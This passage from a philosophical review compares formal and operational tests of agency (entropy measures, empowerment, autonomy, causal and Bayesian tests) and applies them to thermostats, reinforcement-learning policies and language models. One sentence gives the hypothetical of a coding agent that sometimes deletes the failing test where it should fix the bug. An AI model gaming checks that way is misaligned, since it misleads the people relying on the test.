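Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining their asymmetry by predictability and mutual information but decided against it, years before Hafez and colleagues did something similar. Such measures usually assume that a system's statistics stay constant over time, which is often untrue of living systems. They can also miss clear cases. Diving from a cliff is an action, unlike falling from it, but the two differ for only a fraction of a second before gravity and air resistance govern both bodies in the same way.

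ΔH would capture little of this. Suppose sensors record two seconds of each event, 100 times a second. For the dive, A is "push" in one row and "nothing" in the other 199, so H(A) is 0.045 bits. For the accident, A is "nothing" in every row. If the recorded body positions match, the two values of ΔH differ by H(A|S) for the dive, which is at most 0.045 bits. The difference is small because ΔH averages over the log, and the decisive moment is only one row in 200.

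Their alternative is that an agent modulates its coupling with its surroundings. Let x be the state of the system, e the state of its environment and Q the conditions under which the two affect each other. Then

dx/dt = F(x, e; Q)

de/dt = G(x, e; Q)

Δp = M(x), for a limited time, where p is part of Q

The first two lines are symmetrical because each side influences the other. The asymmetry comes from the last line, where the system changes some of the conditions under which both influences operate. For example, the diver's leg muscles change the diver's condition from standing on rock to falling freely, and different physics applies from then on.

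This asymmetry can be present when ΔH is zero and absent when it is not. A mussel that closes whenever a shadow passes changes its whole exchange with the water. But if S includes the shadow, the state determines the action, and in a stationary loop ΔH is zero. The machine that rolls a die in an empty room has a ΔH of −2.58 bits, but it does not modulate any exchange with its surroundings.

Asymmetry based on modulation can disappear, because a modeller can often rewrite a changing condition as one more variable, which makes the equations symmetrical again. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, resist being rewritten this way. Weather also changes conditions, as when a pond freezes over, but they exclude it because an agent modulates its coupling systematically and repeatedly, while the environment typically doesn't. The distinction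 is reasonable, but the equations provide no way to estimate it from a log, whereas ΔH at least has a formula.

### Language models by the enactive conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the same three conditions to language models and concluded that they are not autonomous agents.

Models fail on individuality because people build, run and maintain them, and because it is hard to say what the individual would be. The network is a fixed set of operations, the text passes through it, and the hardware could run another program just as well. Models fail on normativity because their designers chose the error that training reduces, and a bad answer has no consequences for the model. They partly meet the asymmetry condition. A model produces output only when prompted, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare this process to rolling downhill. But each output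 goes back into the model's input, and a model with memory and tools can partly reshape the slope it rolls down.

Their claim that models never notice a mistake unless someone prompts them to look for it has weakened. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length now often stop, reject a step and try another without any prompt from the user. This doesn't meet the normativity condition as they understand it, because the standard of correctness still came from training, but they can no longer cite a failure to notice mistakes as evidence that models don't meet it.

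They also compare a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and keeps track of his aims with notes and photographs. The comparison can also support the case for agency, since Leonard pursues his aims by means of the notes and nobody concludes that he isn't an agent. An enactivist would answer that Leonard also has a body to keep alive and a lifetime of habits from before his injury. That answer makes agency depend entirely on self-maintenance rather than memory.

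### What reward adds

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends a more generous position, which counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents but excludes those trained by supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself to match examples of correct outputs. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

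A small example shows how this sensitivity arises. A robot stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door pays 1 point and ends the trip. The right door pays nothing but leads to a room with a button that pays 10. The robot keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, starting at zero, and after every step it corrects the estimate halfway towards what it has just learned, counting later rewards at 90% of their value:

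new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best estimate in the next room − old estimate)

On its first trip through the right door, the robot gets no reward for choosing the door, so the door's estimate stays at 0. It then presses the button, and the button's estimate rises to 5. On the second trip, the right door's estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, which is already more than the left door can ever be worth. With further trips it approaches 9. The robot comes to prefer the right door because it leads to the button, even though the door itself never gives a reward.

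A robot that tosses a coin at the doors forever does not learn from its experience in this way. It visits the button on about half its trips, however many it makes. Yet in the hallway it has one bit each of choice and effect, while the trained robot has zero of both once it always takes the door with the higher estimate. A supervised network could also learn to take the right door if someone labelled that door "correct", but it would learn this from the label and would learn nothing about the button. Butlin says such systems only learn to produce better outputs in response to individual inputs.

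Hafez and colleagues froze their HalfCheetah policies before testing them, and freezing raises a problem for this account. If an engineer freezes the trained robot and then moves the 10 points to the left door, the robot will keep taking the right door. New consequences no longer affect its behaviour, although past ones explain it. Anyone who still counts the robot as an agent has to say that its history makes the difference. If an engineer typed the same estimates into a second robot by hand, the two would behave identically and get the same score on any measure of S, A and S', but only the first would have learned its preference.

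Some frozen systems store more than a history. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed control, in which an animal represents what its actions lead to and how good those outcomes are. To tell the two apart, they teach a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing away from the lever, and see whether the rat presses less before it can relearn. The frozen robot with two stored numbers would fail such a test, but one with a map of the rooms and a separate record of what each is worth would pass, because changing the record would change its next plan. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats an ability of this sort as the essential property of agents, natural or artificial: the ability to model the outcomes one's actions would have.

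Under Butlin's division, a language model that has only learned to predict text counts as a supervised learner. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, which makes the early steps of successful solutions more likely. Those steps become part of the input for later ones, so this training seems to fit Butlin's description. It can therefore strengthen a model's case for agency on Butlin's account while lowering H(A|S).

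### Agency in degrees

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with five dimensions. Goal-directedness is seeking out certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance. Autonomy is starting to act without being prompted and, at higher levels, learning from experience instead of relying on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is affecting the world without a human intermediary. Planning is making decisions that build on one another over time. Intentionality is acting for reasons, in roughly Davidson's sense.

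On this scheme, a chess program has goals in a minimal sense, because "it wants to capture the queen" helps to predict its moves. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. Dung credits language models with the goal of predicting text accurately but says that ChatGPT lacks autonomy, because it responds only when prompted. On Dung's account, models without additions also lack efficacy, because they only produce text for people to act on. A reinforcement-learning program that plays video games has some autonomy and some efficacy, though its effects stay inside the game. Adding tools changes the verdicts on language models. A support agent that issues credits to a customer's account has some efficacy, even if it has the same weights as the chatbot.

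Dung treats goal-directedness as the basic dimension of agency and gives the example of a robot that selects all its movements at random. The robot starts its own movements and moves things, but it isn't an agent because it pursues no goal. By the February definition, it has plenty of choice and, if its movements alter its surroundings, effect as well. Davidson would find no reason behind its movements, Frankfurt no guidance, Barandiaran and colleagues no norm, and Butlin no learning from consequences. These writers disagree about much else, but all would deny that the robot is an agent, which is good evidence that the three conditions are not sufficient.

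Researchers agree less about how sophisticated machine agency can be. Butlin (2023) argued that reinforcement-learning systems with a model of their environment act for reasons, because they represent and act on facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals. Dung answers that this is only goal-directed control. In his view, full intentional agency also involves beliefs that the system can freely combine and revise. He proposes that a system with such beliefs has full intentional agency if it can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, but he leaves open whether less sophisticated capacities would suffice.

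### Is anything up to a language model?

Luciano Floridi has described language models as "agency without intelligence", which is close to the conclusion that Hafez and colleagues reached by measurement. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), objects that Floridi's definition of an agent is too broad to be useful. His definition covers anything that initiates a change in its environment, and Floridi and a co-author accepted that an earthquake would qualify. Van Lier prefers Steward's narrower definition, which requires that things be up to the agent.

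Van Lier borrows Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability" to describe how an agent behaves in stable patterns that others can learn to expect, but can always depart from them. She finds arguments for and against applying this to language models. The calculated probabilities supply the pattern and sampling supplies the departures, but it is unclear whether a model can decline to produce any text, or settle anything before someone prompts it. For the time being, she regards a chatbot as a dependent part of a larger agent that includes its user, who chooses the prompts and judges the results. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that only the enactive idea of agency, not the intention-based one, could show that such combinations of people and machines are autonomous agents.

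Van Lier later worked with Muñoz-Gil and instead attributed the unpredictability to an agent's individual history, which observers rarely know in full. An agent also develops goals beyond those it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack nuts with a stone may start trying the stone on everything it finds. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that language models don't yet meet this standard. Coscientist, a system built on a language model, can look up the conditions for a chemical reaction and run it on laboratory equipment with little human help. But people gave it the task and told it how to use each tool, so van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider it more of a tool than an agent. They make an exception for the characters in a simulated town, where a language model plans each character's day from a record of that character's own experiences. They say there is a case for calling these characters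 genuine agents within the simulation, although the researchers who built them made no such claim.

This version suggests measuring how much an observer's uncertainty about an action falls when they learn the system's history, which Hafez and colleagues don't do. Suppose half of all cats have learned to push glasses off tables and always do it, and the other half never do. Someone who knows only that a cat is facing a glass has one bit of uncertainty about what it will do, and learning the cat's history removes it. If a model samples "yes" and "no" with equal probability, an observer who has read everything the model has ever received still has one bit of uncertainty about its answer. H(A|S) is one bit in both cases if S leaves out the history, even though the history determines what the cat does and doesn't determine what the model answers.

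### The same randomness, counted for and against

Perrier and Bennett reach a more negative conclusion than van Lier. They argue that before we can ask whether a system plans or pursues goals, we must be able to pick it out, follow it through time, recognise it on another occasion and describe it without contradiction. Agents built on language models make all of this difficult. The model is stateless, so it keeps nothing between calls except what someone puts back into its input. It is stochastic, so the same request can produce conflicting answers. It is also sensitive to wording, so a trivial rephrasing can change the goals the agent appears to have. It interacts with the world only through text, which can lose or distort important information.

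Perrier and Bennett think memory and tools only partly help to give an agent a stable identity. A memory store gives the same unchanged network more text to process. Two agents can share a network and some of their memories, and a developer can swap one store for another, so it is unclear how many agents there are and whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's. They think some of this instability comes with versatility, since a more rigid system would be easier to identify but less useful.

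The same randomness helps a model meet the choice condition. Raising the temperature from zero to one gives the model the choice it lacked under the February definition, but makes it less of an agent by Perrier and Bennett's standard. No experiment on the sampler would settle this disagreement, because both sides accept that the outputs vary.

Distinguishing variation in an agent's actions from variation in its goals can partly reconcile these views. The courier took a different route each day but always aimed for and reached the same door. A coding agent that writes a different working program on each run varies in the same way. If it instead fixes the bug on one run and deletes the test on the next, its goals vary too, and Perrier and Bennett's complaint applies. H(A|S) combines both kinds of variation into a single number.

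### Which of these disputes could evidence settle?

Whether a model's aims survive reruns and rewording is a question of fact. A researcher could give a coding agent one task in 50 wordings, put obstacles in its way, and count how often it reaches the same result. Perrier and Bennett call for measurements of this kind and say that the extent of the problem is largely empirical. Whether a model represents the outcomes of its actions and their value is also a question of fact, although Sion's puzzles with Gemma showed how hard that is to establish.

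The deeper disagreement, which can remain even when the parties agree on every fact, is about whether a goal has to be the system's own. Butlin and Dung accept goals that come from an engineer's reward. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that something else gives every autonomous system its initial goals, as evolution did for animals. An enactivist replies that what matters is whether the system has something at stake, not where its goals came from. An animal dies if it doesn't eat, but a runner loses nothing if it earns no reward.

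A robot that has to find its own charger, and stops for good if it doesn't, has something like a stake in succeeding. But it doesn't make or repair its own parts, so it still fails the individuality condition. Requiring self-maintenance also seems to exclude too much, since a hunger striker acts deliberately against her own survival. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that people also maintain an identity made up of habits and commitments, and that the striker is preserving that identity even though she harms her body. If commitments count, though, it is harder to say why an artificial system that formed and defended its own commitments would have to be alive to be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues do not say that it would, and they describe the organisation an agent needs in terms that are not restricted to living things.

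## Do other formal tests of agency give the same verdicts?

The idea that a goal has to be the system's own is hard to put into a formula, but researchers have turned several other ideas about agency into formal tests. The simple thermostat that heats below 19 degrees, which scores zero on choice and effect, is a useful case for comparing them.

### What could the actions do?

Empowerment, the most information that a system's actions could convey to its later observations, comes from a 2005 proposal by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do. For a system in state s, the formula is

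Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of MI(A;S'|s)

The maximum is taken over every way of picking actions, so it doesn't depend on the system's own policy. Without noise, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the system can reach and tell apart. On an open grid, a robot that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions can reach 5 squares in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits. At the end of a dead-end corridor it can only stay or go back, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit.

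The thermostat's empowerment is also 1 bit, provided its sensor can detect whether the heating has just been on. The thermostat never tries both actions at the same room temperature, but empowerment depends on what would happen if it did. A deterministic agent can therefore score high. A language model that writes alone with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 16.6 bits of one-step empowerment at any sampling temperature, including zero.

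Salge and colleagues require the researcher to set the actions from outside, so the barometer that predicted tomorrow's weather has zero empowerment. They also distinguish the empowerment of an agent that knows the state of the world from that of an agent that doesn't. In the example of the coin wired to a light switch, if the lamp is known to be off, pressing the switch turns it on and not pressing leaves it off, so empowerment is 1 bit. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off and nobody knows which, it has a one-half chance of being on whether or not the switch is pressed, so empowerment is zero.

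Empowerment measures an opportunity to act. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximisation as a way of scoring a state, separate from any model of what the person in it will do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a body and its surroundings. A light switch gives 1 bit to anyone or anything that can press it, and a prisoner's empowerment falls when the cell door closes, although he is the same person. Salge and colleagues mainly use empowerment as a motive. They suggest that organisms without a specific goal behave as if trying to reach high-empowerment states, and they regard zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

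### How far does a system determine itself?

In 2008 Bertschinger and colleagues proposed to measure autonomy by how far a system's own state, and not its environment, determines its next state. Let X be the system's state, E the state of its environment and X' the system's next state. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives the formula as

Autonomy = MI(X';X|E)

This measure attributes to the environment everything E can predict about X', and to the system whatever its own state adds. A looser version, MI(X';X), attributes to the system everything its own state predicts about X'.

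For the thermostat, X is whether the heating is on and E is the room's temperature. The temperature determines the next setting, so autonomy is zero. The looser version can give a different answer. Suppose the temperature is equally often above and below 19 degrees, and stays on the same side from one reading to the next 90% of the time. The present setting then matches the next one 90% of the time, and MI(X';X) is 0.53 bits because the room's temperature changes slowly.

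Many real thermostats do have some autonomy by the stricter formula. One might switch the heating on below 18.5 degrees and off above 19.5, and leave it as it was in between. If half of all readings fall in this gap, and the heating is equally likely to be on or off there, the thermostat's autonomy is 0.5 bits. The hour hand of a clock, observed once an hour, has much more, log₂ 12 or 3.58 bits, because each position determines the next and the room has no influence on the hand.

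*Hybrid Life* (2022) describes proposals that use autonomy as a measure of agency, so that greater self-predictability means more agency. A clock is a problem for these proposals because it is almost perfectly self-predictable and would therefore rate as highly agentic. The proposals are also in tension with the choice condition, which requires some unpredictability.

The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. In the coin toggle, if the system is the device that tosses the coin, autonomy is zero because its next toss doesn't depend on its last. If the system is the lamp and the coin belongs to the environment, autonomy is 1 bit because, once the toss is known, the lamp's old setting determines its new one. The looser version gives the lamp zero because the old setting alone doesn't help predict the new one. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*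 (2018) raises a related objection, that measures built on correlations between variables at different times don't easily distinguish a system from its environment.

### Would the policy change if the consequences did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. Its example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The probability is only 0.30 if it chooses left, so it chooses right.

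A researcher then changes how the world works and gives the mouse repeated trials in which to learn about the change:

1. The researcher moves the cheese, so that it is on the left with probability 0.9. The mouse starts going left.
2. The researcher puts the cheese back and makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. It again starts going left, since that now usually takes it right.
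3. The researcher makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. It no longer responds to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. The researcher makes the mouse's position independent of which way it tries to go. It no longer responds to changes in where the cheese is, which shows that it had been responding because of what its movements achieved.

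A mouse that always takes the better direction has H(A|S) = 0 throughout, so it has neither choice nor effect, yet it is clearly an agent by the causal test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by that test. It blocks the pipe as well as any plug, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents always take the best available option, which real mice don't always do. Another is that the researcher can change each part of the system separately and make the agent aware of the change. This requirement makes the test much more demanding than one that needs only a log.

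Kenton and colleagues apply their test to the thermostat by imagining that someone replaces the heater with a device that cools. At 17 degrees the thermostat switches the device on and keeps it on as the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the new device, they would have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too warm, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on reinforcement learning. A frozen policy generally isn't an agent, because it would keep acting the same way if its actions had different effects, while the training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy.

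Training can also involve more than one agent. In actor-critic methods such as SAC, one part of the program (the critic) learns to predict reward, and another (the actor) learns to take actions that the critic rates highly. In a simple version of this set-up, the procedure identifies both parts as agents because each adapts in this way. If the researcher leaves the critic out of the description, the procedure identifies only the actor.

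In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give a version of this test that maps easily onto the three conditions. They say an agent needs degrees of freedom, influence and, most importantly, adaptation. Degrees of freedom resemble choice, but the decision doesn't have to be uncaused or unpredictable. Influence corresponds to effect. Adaptation, which means acting for the sake of consequences, takes the place of asymmetry. It is a much better candidate for what the coin toggle lacks, because the device would go on tossing its coin even if someone disconnected the switch from the lamp.

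A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify than a frozen runner because people can tell it about changes. Suppose a support agent has one command to approve a refund and another to refuse it, and reads in its instructions that a software fault has swapped the two. A capable model will send the opposite command from then on. MacDermott and colleagues place language models on the highest of four levels of adaptation taken from Dennett, partly because the models can learn from a prompt.

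Whether the policy has changed depends on how it is described. The rule that takes the whole context and gives the next token is the same before and after the news, but the rule that takes a customer's request and gives a command has reversed. Kenton and colleagues use the second kind of description for people, who they say would usually adapt once someone told them about the change, and it seems fair to treat the model in the same way. But many thermostats also reverse what they do when someone moves a lever from "heat" to "cool". The model can handle more changes than a thermostat can, including ones its designers never thought of, and MacDermott and colleagues propose the number of changes a system can handle as one measure of adaptation.

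### Which explanation fits the behaviour better?

Dennett argued that we can explain a system's behaviour mechanically or by attributing beliefs and goals to it, and that we call something an agent when the second kind of explanation works well. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. Let D be the probability that a mixture of mechanical hypotheses gives to the observed actions, and G the probability that a mixture of goal-seeking hypotheses gives to them. If an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

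P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tested it on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each mechanical hypothesis was a table that gave a direction for every combination of the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. Under each goal-seeking hypothesis, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The results below are negative logarithms of D and G, so a lower number means a better fit.

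| Behaviour | Mechanical | Goal-seeking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, probability 0.92 |

When the triangle moves at random, it has about two bits of choice per step, the maximum for four directions, and the test gives it only a 0.08 probability of being an agent. However, neither explanation fits its movement well. A model that assigns each direction equal probability would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either.

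Orseau and colleagues assume that every system is either an agent or a device, which can produce odd results when neither description fits. Suppose the coin toggle runs for 100 steps, with the lamp on for 50 and off for 50, and presses the switch in half of each. Under their formulas, where lower scores are better, the mechanical hypothesis requires estimates of two press rates, one for when the lamp is on and one for when it is off, and scores 72.8. The goal-seeking hypothesis, that the toggle is trying and often failing to keep the lamp on, requires an estimate of only one error rate and scores 71.4. The formulas therefore give the coin toggle a 0.80 probability of being an agent, although a fair coin scores 69.3 and explains its behaviour better than either hypothesis.

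Kenton and colleagues had warned about cases like this. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, its mechanical description is already very short, so describing it in terms of a goal can hardly be shorter. They also object that the calculation considers only what a system actually does, so it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

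The thermostat is on the borderline, since "if it is below the setting, heat" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues see a much stronger case for describing AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes moves, in terms of goals. The network reacts to the board without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. By the same reasoning, a frozen policy that makes HalfCheetah run well is an agent, although the causal test generally excludes it.

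How strongly this test favours an agent depends on how the observer penalises each kind of explanation. If the mechanical hypotheses include every possible computer program, one of them is a general planner with a goal written into it. Every agent is then also a device, and the advantage of calling it an agent cannot exceed the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising computing time as well, but they note that everything may then look like an agent, because the time that goal-seeking hypotheses spend planning is not penalised. They suggest an extra penalty on those hypotheses to compensate.

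### Does the rule itself change?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system transforms its input. They distinguish three classes, where I is the input, R is the response and ε is random error:

- Class I: R(t) = α(t)·I(t) + ε(t). The system scales its input by a factor α, which may change over time but doesn't depend on the input.
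- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The system applies a fixed rule T, which can filter or reshape the input so that nobody could recover it from the response.
- Class III: R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, with T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t). The rule itself changes in response to what the system has done.

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents. This is a necessary condition and they don't claim that it is sufficient.

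Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and thermostats that use on/off feedback under Class II, although most people would take these to be the same thing. The thermostat they simulate for Class I switches between two values of α at regular intervals, regardless of its input, so it behaves more like a timer. An ordinary thermostat doesn't fit their equation for Class I, because its response depends on whether the temperature is above or below a threshold, and someone who knows only that the heating is on can't work out whether the room is at 12 degrees or 18. It does fit the equation for Class II. Neither of these lower classes is enough for agency, so their verdict is the same either way.

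Their example of Class II is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. For Class III they add a mechanism that slowly adjusts the component's sensitivity according to its recent activity. They drive each device with a regular signal and plot output against input. The thermostat's plot is two fixed lines. The memristor traces a repeating loop, which shows that its response depends on its past. The adjusting memristor's loop drifts, which they take as the sign that its rule is changing.

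It is unclear why the plain memristor isn't in Class III. Its resistance converts input to output, and the output changes the resistance, as the equation for G requires. Kagan and colleagues exclude it because the law governing its resistance stays fixed. But the adjusting memristor also follows fixed equations, and its sensitivity is another variable in them that changes more slowly. Whether something counts as a changing state or a changing rule seems to depend partly on how a researcher writes the equations.

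This matters for systems with frozen weights, which Kagan and colleagues don't discuss. A frozen HalfCheetah policy belongs to Class II because the same observation always leads to the same torques or the same probabilities of torques. During training, it was in Class III. A language model with frozen weights also has a fixed rule if we count the whole context as its input. If we count only the latest message, the rule changes with every reply added to the context, which puts the model in Class III. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, under Class III. With frozen weights, such a network belongs there only on the second reading, which would also put the plain memristor in that class.

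### Does a perfect optimiser lose its freedom?

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) offers the proposal closest to the choice condition. Kapelko finds two requirements in earlier work on agency. An agent must be free, meaning that no short formula can predict its behaviour, and it must pursue goals effectively. These requirements appear to conflict, because an ideal optimiser always does what is best, which makes it predictable and therefore not free by the first requirement. The same conflict arose for the agent that had no choice because it always took the better action.

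Kapelko answers that an agent consists of its accumulated experience as well as its program, so an observer who knew what it was optimising would still need its entire history to predict it. This doesn't help the optimiser meet the choice condition. Unless it has ties to break, the uncertainty disappears once S includes the history, as it did with the cats that had or hadn't learned to push glasses off tables.

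Kapelko therefore defines agency as a balance between two drives. Curiosity leads the agent to situations that its model of the world predicts badly, and empowerment leads it to states with many options whose results it can predict. The agent is supposed to minimise a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a term for any further goals. As written, minimising this sum would reduce empowerment unless empowerment had a negative weight, as Kapelko presumably intends. Kapelko also proposes scoring a system by the distance between the reward it effectively pursues and the reward of an ideal agent, but doesn't compute this distance for any system. Kapelko acknowledges that the definition has weak formal grounds.

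The coin toggle, the thermostat and a frozen policy trained only to run would all fail this definition, since none seeks out surprises or options. A language model might seek both on an open-ended task, but nobody has measured whether it balances them as the definition requires.

### Verdicts on five systems

The table assumes a complete log, a thermostat with a single threshold, a random number generator outside S, and a language model that always gives the same output for the same text at temperature zero. A dagger (†) marks entries inferred from a test's definition. The other entries come directly from the papers that proposed the tests. Empowerment and autonomy are quantities with no defined threshold for agency.

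The three conditions are the only test that gives different verdicts in the last two columns. Every other test gives a language model the same verdict whether it samples its replies or always picks the most likely token.

| Test | Coin toggle | Thermostat | Frozen reinforcement-learning policy | Language model at temperature zero | Language model sampled in dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditions | Agent† | Not an agent† | Agent if it samples its actions; otherwise not† | Not an agent† | Agent |
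| Empowerment | 1 bit if the lamp's state is known† | 1 bit† | Above zero† | Above zero if the other party responds to it† | Above zero if the other party responds to it† |
| Autonomy, MI(X';X\|E) | 0† | 0† | 0 if it has no memory† | Above zero if the stored conversation is part of the system† | Above zero if the stored conversation is part of the system† |
| Causal test | Not an agent† | Not an agent alone; agent with its designers | Generally not an agent alone; agent with its training | Agent if learning from the prompt counts† | Agent if learning from the prompt counts† |
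| Agents and devices | Agent with probability 0.80, but neither explanation fits† | Borderline | Agent if it performs well† | Agent if a simple goal predicts its replies† | Agent if a simple goal predicts its replies† |
| Class III, necessary for agency | Fails† | Fails | Fails† | Meets it only if the context counts as part of the rule† | Meets it only if the context counts as part of the rule† |
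| Balance of curiosity and empowerment | Not an agent† | Not an agent† | Not an agent† | Unknown† | Unknown† |

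## Can an operational definition settle whether a system is an agent?

The formal tests for agency give results that conflict as much for a coin wired to a light switch as for a language model. More data would not resolve the conflict, because the researchers who developed the tests disagree about what to measure. An operational definition ends that disagreement by stipulating what to measure.

### Defining a concept by its measurement

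The American physicist Percy Bridgman argued for operational definitions in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to apply it, so the meaning of "length" lies in the steps of measuring a length. He wanted to spare physicists another surprise like Einstein's finding about simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that all observers would agree on whether two distant events happened at the same time. Einstein specified a way to check, using light signals, and found that observers in relative motion would get different answers.

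People who disagree about what agency is can still agree on the value of H(A|S) in a log. Hafez and colleagues rely on this when they say that current AI has agency "under our operational definition".

Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, the length we measure with a ruler and the distance an astronomer calculates from light are two concepts. Physicists can use one name for both because the results agree wherever both methods work. Hafez and colleagues measured the simulated runner by sorting joint positions into bins and the conversations by counting tokens, but they report no system that they measured both ways. By Bridgman's standard, the runner's agency and the chatbot's agency are so far two concepts with the same name.

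The standard objection to operational definitions is that a measurement can miss what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer hanging in direct sunlight reads too high, because the sun heats the glass above the temperature of the air. If the temperature of the air were by definition whatever the thermometer reads, that reading could not be wrong. We can correct it only because our idea of temperature goes beyond one instrument.

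Hafez and colleagues could say that they are only stipulating what they mean by "agency". Nobody could then refute their verdict on language models, but it also wouldn't help someone who wonders whether a chatbot really acts. If they are instead claiming to have captured what agency is, there can be counterexamples, and the coin toggle is one. They describe agency in their abstract as "the capacity to act on predictions", but the toggle meets all three conditions without predicting anything. The forward and backward uncertainties in the asymmetry condition are those of whoever analyses the log, so the condition doesn't require the system itself to have any expectations.

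### Choosing a level of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders make explicit that whether a system is an agent depends on how it is described. They use the term "level of abstraction" for the set of features that an observer decides to record. Symons and Abumusab repeat an example of Floridi's in *Social Agency for Artifacts* (2024). A person ordering a wine needs to know its maker, region, vintage and price, which are irrelevant to a person tasting it, so the two need different levels of abstraction.

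Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent at a given level of abstraction if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing its state. An autonomous system can also change its state without a stimulus. An adaptable system can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a machine counts as adaptable can depend on the level at which it is observed, as with the machine Donald Michie built from matchboxes in 1961 to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads, one colour per possible move, and Michie drew a bead at random to find the machine's next move. After a win he added beads of the colours it had played, and after a loss he took some away. An observer who records a single game sees no learning, while one who records a hundred games sees the machine's play change. An observer who also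 records the beads sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing them, and no change of rule. Floridi and Sanders make the same point about software that learns, which looks adaptable until the observer reads the code.

Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) applied this undemanding idea of agency to language models. The announcement of a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Floridi thinks models lack understanding, whereas Hafez and colleagues think they lack self-monitoring. An engineer could provide that self-monitoring by adding a program that computes and regulates P, but this wouldn't give the model understanding.

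### Does every ingredient of agency need a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further than Floridi and Sanders. They divide the enactive conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four ingredients and argue that deciding whether a system has each one requires a prior commitment. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.

An agent needs a boundary separating it from its surroundings. Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Abel and colleagues also cite Nan Jiang's work on a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Jiang proved that important quantities, including which policy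 is optimal, can change with the boundary. Likewise, whether a language model that samples meets the choice condition depends on whether S includes the seed.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings qualifies, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Testing for this condition requires a causal model, and the result depends on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own procedure, which finds two agents in an actor-critic program if the model includes the critic and one if it does not.

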